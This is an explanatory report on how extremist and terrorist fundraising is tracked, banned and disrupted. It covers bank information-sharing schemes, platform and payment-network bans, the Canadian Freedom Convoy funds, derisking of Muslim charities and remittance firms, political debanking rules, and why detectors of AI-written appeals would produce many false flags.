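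Section 314(b) lets financial firms share suspicions with each other. More than 7,200 firms have registered, and over 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing. A little over 80 of those concerned terrorism, which is roughly 4% of the terrorism reports that American firms file in a year. Among reports of all kinds, 1.4% mentioned sharing, so firms seem readier to consult each other about terrorism than about other crimes, though they still do so in very few cases. When two banks share information, they may discover that their customers are paying the same person, but they won't learn what the appeal for donations said.

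Britain's main public-private partnership, the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, has more than 200 members. In the year to March 2026 it led directly or indirectly to 105 arrests and the discovery of 326 new suspects and 1,638 new accounts, according to the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. In a newer project, Data Fusion, law enforcement agencies and eight large banks combine their data, and five banks have lent staff to a joint team. Since July 2025 the project has sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to investigators and more than 50 to banks. The National Crime Agency plans to add large language models and expand the project into a full intelligence service by 2027-28.

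These are respectable results, but they cover economic crime in general. The agency doesn't say how many of the arrests or suspects were linked to terrorism, although terrorist financing is one of nine priorities it has agreed with regulators and ministers. The word "indirectly" also means that the results could include arrests the police would have made anyway.

Britain is now trying to bring in technology companies as well. Its Online Crime Centre, announced in March 2026, is meant to let financial, telecoms, technology and cybersecurity companies share data with the authorities and with each other. It will focus at first on fraud and common types of cybercrime. In an earlier case that suggests how it might work, Thai police helped British investigators trace a box of British SIM cards that had been seized at the border on its way to scam compounds. Phone companies then shared the numbers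 with banks and technology companies, which could look for linked accounts that scammers had opened.

A phone number from that box was a strong clue because hardly anyone would have had an honest reason to use it. Clues about donations are rarely as clear. If a platform refers someone for posting an appeal for Gaza, that clue would fit thousands of honest people. The Online Crime Centre's methods may therefore work less well for terrorist financing than for fraud.

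Since 2017, Australia's financial intelligence unit has run the Fintel Alliance, a partnership in which analysts from banks and government agencies work side by side. Europol, the EU's police agency, has also had a partnership with banks since 2017, but it deals mainly with general patterns of crime rather than named customers. Neither partnership has shown publicly that it can regularly identify small donations to extremists.

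European privacy law limits how far such partnerships can go. Five Dutch banks set up a company in 2020 to monitor some of their customers' payments jointly, but decided to wind it down after the EU agreed tighter limits on this kind of sharing. The EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will allow regulated firms and the authorities to form partnerships, subject to data-protection checks, and will restrict which customers they can discuss. Crowdfunding sites will be able to join, but a social network that only carries the appeal will not, even though it may have the most useful information.

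The limits protect innocent people. In the United States, 464 agencies can search the database of financial reports. If a platform referred 1,000 people to a bank and the bank reported them all as a precaution, the 990 innocent people among them would be in such a database without knowing it. The platform could instead send its referrals to the financial intelligence unit, which would discard the weak ones and ask banks about the rest. This would take longer, and the unit would need staff who can judge a fundraising appeal in Urdu or Somali, but far fewer innocent people would come to a bank's attention.

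RUSI's 2019 paper urged governments to encourage collaboration between agencies and across borders. On 2 December 2026, RUSI's webinar *The Abuse of Social Media for Terrorist Financing* presented a new briefing by Gonzalo Saiz on how online appeals and private messages direct supporters towards payment channels. The briefing considers how better reporting and closer cooperation between platforms and financial firms could help connect online activity with transactions. The imaginary bank lacked that connection, so Saiz's proposal addresses the right problem, but it remains a proposal. After seven years of similar advice, the main obstacles are probably legal and commercial, because a platform that refers its users risks complaints and lawsuits and earns nothing from correct referrals.

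### What AI-written appeals change for a bank

The webinar on Blazakis's briefing listed automated appeals and micro-targeting (tailoring a message to a narrow group of people) among the ways a fundraiser could use a language model. A bank sees the resulting payments but not the appeals or the targeting. If an AI-written post brings in 120 donors instead of 100, the organiser's bank receives 20 more payments of $40, or a single payout of $4,800 instead of $4,000. Monitoring software therefore performs about as well as it did before, and it was already not very good at spotting small donations.

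With good AI translation, a group that once collected from a single diaspora might get gifts from unconnected people in a dozen countries. Those gifts could make an account more conspicuous if the organiser had told the bank to expect only a salary. But international relief charities also receive money from strangers in many countries, so a false charity might come to look more like a real one.

The bigger change may come when an analyst investigates an alert. Analysts who look up an unfamiliar charity have often learned something from a clumsy website or a vague explanation of where the money goes. AI can produce a professional website and a plausible letter for almost nothing, so analysts now learn less from them. They would learn more by calling the hospital the charity says it supplied, but an analyst with 15 other alerts to clear that day is unlikely to call.

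## What do bans and account closures achieve, and whom do they harm?

Crowdfunding sites, payment firms and social networks set their own rules and can usually close an extremist group's account without a judge's approval, even if no court has convicted the group and no government has listed it. Bans are therefore the main control on far-right fundraising, much of which is legal. They reduce a movement's income only if its donors don't follow it elsewhere. Banks can also use the same power against a mosque or an aid agency that has done nothing wrong.

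### What the companies forbid

GoFundMe prohibits campaigns that it considers, at its sole discretion, to support hate, violence or terrorism, as well as campaigns for the legal defence of people accused of violent crimes. PayPal bars payments that promote hate, violence or racial intolerance. Stripe, which processes payments for many websites, has a narrower rule against organisations that promote or celebrate unlawful violence. A group that preaches racial inequality but never mentions violence could therefore break PayPal's rules and comply with Stripe's. GiveSendGo's restrictions are closer to what the law itself prohibits, and its founders defend hosting unpopular causes on free speech grounds.

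Meta, YouTube and TikTok ban terrorist groups and many hateful organisations that no government has designated. They also ban praising these groups or raising money for them. X has a rule against violent and hateful entities, while Telegram's terms forbid promoting violence in public channels. In 2019 RUSI urged social media companies to explicitly prohibit terrorist financing, to show that they apply sanctions lists correctly, and to stop terrorist videos from earning money through advertising or Super Chat, a YouTube feature that lets viewers pay to highlight their comments.

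X seems to have failed at the easiest of these tasks, refusing payments from people on a public sanctions list, although it has described its approach to paid features as "robust and secure". The Tech Transparency Project's *U.S.-Sanctioned Terrorists Enjoy Premium Boost on X* identified apparently paid accounts in the names of an adviser to al-Qaida, a founder of Hezbollah and a senior Houthi official. American companies need a licence to do business with such people, and X's own terms exclude them from its premium service, according to Army Times (2025).

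The subscription costs $8 a month and makes posts more prominent in X's feed. After the Tech Transparency Project reported 28 such accounts in 2024, X suspended some and removed the badges from others, but several bought new ones within a month, Deccan Herald reported. The researchers later counted more than 200 accounts linked to terrorist and other sanctioned groups. In February 2026 they found over two dozen more badges on accounts of sanctioned Iranian officials and organisations, according to Campaign for Accountability's *Sanctioned Iranian Officials Get X Premium Benefits Amid Protester Crackdown* (2026).

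A badge usually means that someone has paid, but it doesn't prove who owns the account. In these cases the account holders paid X, so the finding concerns the reach they bought, which helps a group that asks for donations. At $8 each, 200 accounts would earn X only $1,600 a month, so weak checking is a more likely explanation than greed for why these accounts have badges.

### Why one payment company can close many sites

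Crowdfunding sites often don't handle donations themselves. GoFundMe told a Canadian House of Commons committee that its payment partners process, hold and pay out all the money, and that these partners rely on banks and card networks. When a donor gives by card, the processor passes the payment to a bank that accepts card payments for merchants, and the card network connects that bank with the donor's bank.

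Each company in this chain can impose conditions on the next. If Visa or Mastercard objects to a type of payment, it can fine the merchant's bank, which can tell the processor to stop handling those payments. The processor can then drop every site that carries them. Ten crowdfunding sites that share a processor could all lose the ability to accept card donations in one afternoon. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped for breaking the rules or causing losses. Other banks check this list before accepting a new merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years.

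In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks later said the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue. That figure may be too high, since WikiLeaks was campaigning against the blockade, but a group that depends on small card donations has few good alternatives to these companies.

Bans by card networks are imprecise because the networks see merchants and categories of payment but know very little about individual campaigns. A crowdfunding site can remove one false charity and leave 10,000 honest ones online, but a card network dissatisfied with the site may cut off all of them.

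A refusal by one payment company has less effect than a refusal by a whole payment network. PayPal stopped working with GiveSendGo in January 2021, after the site hosted fundraisers for people who travelled to Washington before the attack on the Capitol. GiveSendGo found other processors and a year later was collecting millions for protesters in Canada.

### Do bans reduce income?

The ideal study would compare the change in a movement's total income after a ban with the change over the same period in similar movements that were not banned. It would have to count cash, merchandise and cryptocurrency as well as donations on the site that imposed the ban, to avoid counting money that moved elsewhere as lost. No published study of an extremist movement seems to have done all this. Researchers have mostly measured attention, which is easier to observe.

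The broadest evidence comes from Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who studied 165 bans affecting 101 online influencers. They compared how often people searched for the influencers on Google and read about them on Wikipedia before and after the bans. They estimated that the bans had cut Google searches by 63% and Wikipedia views by 43% after a year. These measures cover the whole public, so they would also reflect any fame an influencer regained on another platform.

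In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, two researchers at Meta, examined six occasions on which Facebook removed leading members of hateful organisations. The organisations' audiences then posted and viewed less hateful content. Facebook's data did not cover what the same people did on other sites, and Meta has an interest in showing that its removals work.

People who lose an entire platform together may behave differently, because moving is easier when friends move at the same time. After the Capitol attack, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with the American right, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Horta Ribeiro and another group of colleagues used data on Americans' browsing to follow Parler's users, and found that they became more active on similar fringe sites and that their total activity on such sites did not fall.

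The attention a banned figure receives is also an unreliable guide to how much money he makes. Most of the large platforms banned Alex Jones, the American conspiracy theorist behind Infowars, in the summer of 2018, and PayPal dropped the business soon afterwards. An economist who testified for families suing Jones in 2022 estimated that his companies' revenue had averaged about $53 million a year from late 2015 to 2018 and reached nearly $65 million in 2021. Jones used his broadcasts to sell food supplements and survival gear from his own shop, and regular customers may have kept buying even as casual viewers forgot him. He might still have earned more without the bans, since 2021 was a good year for sellers of survival gear.

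Nick Fuentes is a clearer case of displacement, in which a blocked fundraiser moves to another platform or payment method. YouTube removed his channel in February 2020, and from April he earned the DLive income that Squire later traced. He lost that income when DLive suspended him. Nobody has published comparable figures for his earnings on YouTube before DLive or on his own site after it, so the effect of either ban on his total income is unknown.

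Losing a platform is likely to hurt people most if they depend on new viewers finding them there. Most of the streamers in Squire's sample earned so little on DLive that learning to run an independent website might not be worth the effort. A broadcaster whose income comes from two rich donors would probably lose less, because he can send them a new link.

### The Canadian convoy

In early 2022 Canada's "Freedom Convoy" protest movement lost its main fundraising site, moved to another and then lost nearly all the money it had raised there. The movement had brought hundreds of trucks to Ottawa on 28 January to oppose vaccination rules and other Covid-19 restrictions. The trucks blocked the city centre for about three weeks, and other protesters closed border crossings.

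Many of the convoy's participants were peaceful, and the convoy as a whole was not an extremist movement. But it attracted members of Diagolon, which the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) described as an extremist organisation. On 14 February police seized 14 firearms near the blocked crossing at Coutts, Alberta, and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder, though none was convicted of that charge.

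One of the organisers, Tamara Lich, raised nearly C$10.1 million on GoFundMe from more than 120,000 donors, about C$84 each on average. According to Global News' *Emergencies Act inquiry*, GoFundMe was concerned almost immediately by how fast money was arriving. It put the campaign under review on 2 February and later spoke to Ottawa's mayor and deputy police chief, who both disputed that the protest was legal. GoFundMe decided that the demonstration had "become an occupation" and announced refunds of all but C$1 million. The Logic reported that donations to other sites and to cryptocurrency campaigns then "exploded".

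GiveSendGo took in over C$12 million, more than GoFundMe had, but many of its donors were probably new rather than displaced from GoFundMe. Of the donations to the main GoFundMe campaign, 86% came from Canada. For GiveSendGo's campaign, only about 35% did, while 59% came from the United States. News of the ban may have attracted Americans who had not heard of the first campaign, or GiveSendGo's usual audience may have been more American. *Fundraiser for trucker protest demonstrates the case for Bitcoin* (Brownell and Reevely, 2022) reported that the bitcoin appeal started the day before GoFundMe's review, so it was not purely a reaction to the ban.

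Hardly any of this money reached the protesters. The organisers had trouble opening accounts, so GiveSendGo's co-founder Jacob Wells agreed to collect donations through his own payment processing and forward them. A lawyer offered his trust account in Canada, but a payment processor blocked the transfer, and a civil injunction then froze the funds. Of about C$25 million raised by all methods, C$18 million went back to donors, and a third party held C$6.2 million while the courts decided who should get it. The organisers spent about C$1 million, or 4%, mostly on fuel.

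The bitcoin appeal raised far less than the crowdfunding sites, but much more of its money reached protesters. Organisers distributed about C$800,000 in bitcoin to them, and the authorities could recover only about half of what the appeal had raised.

GoFundMe had announced its refunds before the government invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February, the first use of the law since it took effect in 1988. An order that applied from 15 to 23 February required banks, crowdfunding sites and other firms to stop serving anyone involved in the banned protests, and to report those customers to the police or the intelligence service. A finance official told the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency (2022) that firms had frozen about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products containing some C$8 million. The firms began unfreezing them on 21 February and finished by 24 February.

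The order also required crowdfunding sites to register with Fintrac if they held money belonging to anyone it covered. Registration normally takes about 30 days and the order was in effect for only eight, so no site registered before it ended. Before 2022, Canadian law regulated only the sites' payment processors, as GNET explained.

The government said the order was meant to cut off money for illegal activity and dissuade people from taking part. Officials stressed that the banks, not ministers, had decided which accounts to freeze. In most cases the banks acted on names from the federal police, who denied giving them a list of donors. But the order also required firms to identify further customers themselves. A representative of Canada's credit unions called stories of people losing access to their accounts over C$25 donations "a little bit of hyperbole". He was less comfortable with the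 discretion given to his members, saying "nobody wants to have that power", according to openparliament.ca.

A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test for an emergency. The Post Millennial reported that the inquiry's commissioner, Paul Rouleau, considered the freezes appropriate but said that people who left the protest should have had a clearer way to get their accounts back, and that freezing someone's account because their spouse had taken part was unjust.

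A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that no emergency had existed, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in January 2026. The appeal court's reasoning about the bank accounts is more useful for other cases. It held that freezing an account was not in itself a "seizure" under the constitution, because the protection against seizure covers privacy and the bank had not told anyone about the customer's finances. But it found that making banks hand over customers' records without a warrant was unconstitutional.

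The Federal Court of Appeal considered the lack of a warrant or any other prior approval the worst problem, but it also criticized how banks chose which customers to report. The police had advised banks to "leverage the news" when they were unsure whom to report, and to use what they could find online and on social media. The court called the idea that banks might rely on such information "troubling in the extreme". It suggested several less intrusive alternatives, including a reliable source of names, a higher standard of suspicion, a way for customers to challenge the decision, and a rule requiring police to get a court's permission before using the records to prosecute protesters.

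On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal in the Emergencies Act case (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). The government accuses the lower courts of judging it "with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (CP24, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which brought one of the challenges, accepts that emergency powers are necessary in extreme circumstances but says they also threaten the rule of law (*Emergencies Act Case*, 2026).

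Whatever the Supreme Court decides, GoFundMe, a payment processor and an ordinary court injunction blocked most of the crowdfunded money without the emergency freezes. They could do this because the campaign was famous and its organisers used their own names. They would have few of those advantages against a fake charity that raises $4,000 and disappears.

### Does AI make it cheaper to start again?

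A banned fundraiser has to replace the appeal, the accounts, a way of receiving money and the audience. Generative AI can rewrite an appeal and make a new logo, website and set of pictures in minutes. It can also give each copy different wording and images, so software looking for the removed version may not recognise the new one.

AI would help some fundraisers very little after a ban. The sanctioned account holders on X bought new badges for $8 without sophisticated technology. A known movement can usually republish its old text, and its main loss is its list of followers. If a group had 20,000 followers and only 2,000 find its new page, it can use AI to write to those 2,000 more often, but AI can't reach the other 18,000 unless the group kept their contact details.

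A false charity loses less when its page is removed, because its donors are strangers who don't need to recognise its name. Suppose a volunteer takes two days to set up a convincing page, and the page stays up for three. If AI cuts the work to an hour, the volunteer can have a replacement ready before the first page disappears. The charity still needs somewhere to receive the money. Banks and payment firms check identities. Criminals sell AI-made documents to get around these checks, but a rejected application or a frozen balance sets the fundraisers back more than a deleted post. Closing the payment account will therefore probably remain effective for longer than removing the page.

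No published experiment has measured how much faster banned fundraisers recover with AI. A platform could estimate this from its records by comparing how soon removed campaigns returned in, say, 2022 and 2026, and how much the replacements raised. The platform would first have to recognise the replacements, and the best AI-assisted ones would be the hardest to find.

### Aid groups, mosques and remittance firms

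Banks often turn away customers whom they don't suspect of anything. If a small charity working in Syria earns its bank £300 a year and checking its transfers costs £1,000, the bank can save money by closing the account. Derisking means refusing a whole class of customers for this kind of reason. Closing the account also spares the bank the small chance of a very large fine, but it harms the charity and the people the charity helps.

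The best-known American data come from *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), a survey of 305 charities that work abroad, published by the Charity & Security Network. Two-thirds had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37% and higher fees 33%, while only 6% had lost accounts, although closures attract the most publicity. Delays can do serious harm, since a transfer that arrives three weeks late can be useless after an earthquake. Forty-two percent of the charities said they carried cash when banks failed them. In these cases, the banks' caution made the money easier to steal and harder for investigators to trace. The survey is almost ten years old and relied on self-reporting by the charities.

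Muslims and their organisations seem to suffer more than most. In a survey by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, an American research group, 27% of Muslims reported problems with banks, compared with 12% of the general public. The survey covered individuals and could not establish why each problem had occurred. In Britain, HSBC stopped serving Islamic Relief, one of the largest Muslim charities, over concerns that its aid money might reach terrorists abroad.

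HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014, saying only that the mosque had fallen outside the bank's "risk appetite". The mosque had once been notorious for an extremist preacher, but new trustees had run it since 2005. The trustees discovered that World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to screen customers, had listed the mosque under terrorism. The database's owner apologised and paid damages in 2017. Many banks consult the same few databases, so a mistake in one of them can lead several banks to turn away the same customer.

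Remittance firms, which migrants use to send money to relatives, have lost accounts on a larger scale. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of the money-transfer companies that responded, and 45% of their agents, could no longer get banking services. Somalia was especially exposed because it had few working banks and its people received more than $1 billion a year from relatives abroad. In 2013, Barclays tried to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest Somali remittance firm, but a court temporarily stopped it. If the account had closed, some money would have moved to hawala brokers or to travellers with cash, but a family whose $100 arrived late might have gone without food.

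Terrorist-financing rules are only part of why banks close accounts. The US Treasury concluded in its 2023 strategy on derisking that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, although compliance costs affect profitability. FATF has said for years that its standards require banks to assess customers individually and do not justify dropping whole groups. A bank can agree with that and still decide that individual assessment is too expensive.

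FATF's latest remedy is a June 2026 change to Recommendation 6, on asset freezes, so that sanctions do not block the money, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs. Countries will have to apply exemptions that the Security Council had already adopted in Resolutions 2664, 2761 and 2615, according to The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus*. For example, if an aid agency has to pay a port fee that benefits someone on a UN sanctions list, the payment need not violate the freeze.

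The change should make lawyers at banks and aid agencies less nervous, but it leaves two large gaps. The UN exemptions apply to UN sanctions, so they do not automatically cover groups that only national governments have listed, such as Hamas, though some governments, including that of the United States, have adopted their own exemptions. The change also does not oblige a bank to keep an unprofitable customer. For a small charity, the change may matter less than the cost of proving where its money went.

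According to Regulation Asia's *Financial Action Task Force* page, a RUSI analyst warned in May 2026 that new payment rules could also cause more derisking because the guidance on what information banks must send with payments is unclear. If a bank in a poor country can't supply a standard address for every recipient, the sending bank may decide to avoid the whole country.

### Accounts closed for political reasons

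American conservatives have complained for years that banks close accounts because of customers' opinions. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that forbids what it calls "politicized or unlawful debanking". It told regulators to stop pressuring banks over "reputational risk", the chance that a customer will embarrass a bank. Regulators also had to look for banks that had closed accounts over customers' lawful political or religious views, and could fine those banks.

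The order says that after the attack on the Capitol, federal officials suggested that banks look, without specific evidence of a crime, for customers who had shopped at certain sporting-goods stores or used words such as "Trump" or "MAGA" in payments. Such a search has the same flaw as the Canadian police's advice to follow the news, because millions of people fit the description and almost none of them had taken part in any attack.

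It is unclear how often banks close accounts over politics. In February 2025 Reuters searched 8,361 complaints to the federal consumer finance agency about closed accounts and found only 35 that mentioned politics, religion, conservatives or Christians. But banks often give no reason, so customers might not know that politics played a part. In December 2025 the regulator of national banks published preliminary findings that the nine largest had policies between 2020 and 2023 restricting services to lawful businesses such as oil, firearms and adult entertainment. Those policies targeted industries, so they are weak evidence that banks punished individual customers for their political views.

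Banks reply that they don't close accounts for political reasons and that regulators pushed them to avoid risky customers. Their trade associations welcomed much of the order. Banks also say they can't always defend a closure in public, even when they have a good reason for it, because they must keep suspicious activity reports secret. That secrecy protects investigations, but it also keeps outsiders from telling a justified closure from a prejudiced one.

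Trump's order is in tension with the memorandum he signed seven weeks later, which told the Treasury to help banks find the funders of domestic political violence. A bank may now face a penalty if it drops a right-wing group for its opinions, but if it keeps a left-wing group, it may worry that officials will later say it ignored warning signs. Banks could satisfy both by judging customers only on evidence of crime, but the memorandum's references to political beliefs make that harder. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce financial firms into punishing a group for its speech.

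Britain has concentrated on how banks close accounts. In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage obtained internal documents in which his bank, Coutts, discussed his views before closing his account. Since April 2026 banks have generally had to give 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing any account opened from that date. The rule would help a charity that its bank considers too expensive to serve, but because it has exceptions for suspected serious crime, a charity mistakenly suspected of financing terrorism might still have its account frozen without explanation.

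### Would detecting AI-written appeals cause more wrongful closures?

Even software that detected AI writing perfectly would be a poor guide to which appeals are false, though a payment company might want it, especially if criminals become known for using AI-written appeals. Suppose a crowdfunding site hosts 10,000 appeals after a disaster. Ten are false. AI wrote eight of the false appeals and 60% of the honest ones. The software would flag 6,002 appeals, of which only eight, or about one in 750, would be false. That is slightly better than choosing appeals at random, which would find one false appeal in every 1,000 on average.

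Real detectors also make more mistakes with some people's writing than with others'. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by people taking a test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified about 61% of these essays as AI-written, apparently because of their limited vocabulary, but made hardly any mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may be better, but any remaining bias would harm migrants raising money for their home countries, whose payments already attract suspicion because of where they go.

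The harm would depend on how the company responded to a flag. If an employee only asked which hospital would receive the money, an honest organiser would lose an hour. If software froze the account until someone could review it, the organiser could lose the few days in which most people give. Companies under pressure to act fast will be tempted to freeze accounts first, particularly when refunding donors costs them little.

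A better check would test the appeal's claims, regardless of who wrote it. A site could confirm the charity's registration, call the hospital and release the money in stages as receipts arrive. Such checks are slower and cost more than running a detector, and the smallest charities would again find them hardest to pass. A village group with no registration or receipts may be honest but can look much like a fake charity on paper.
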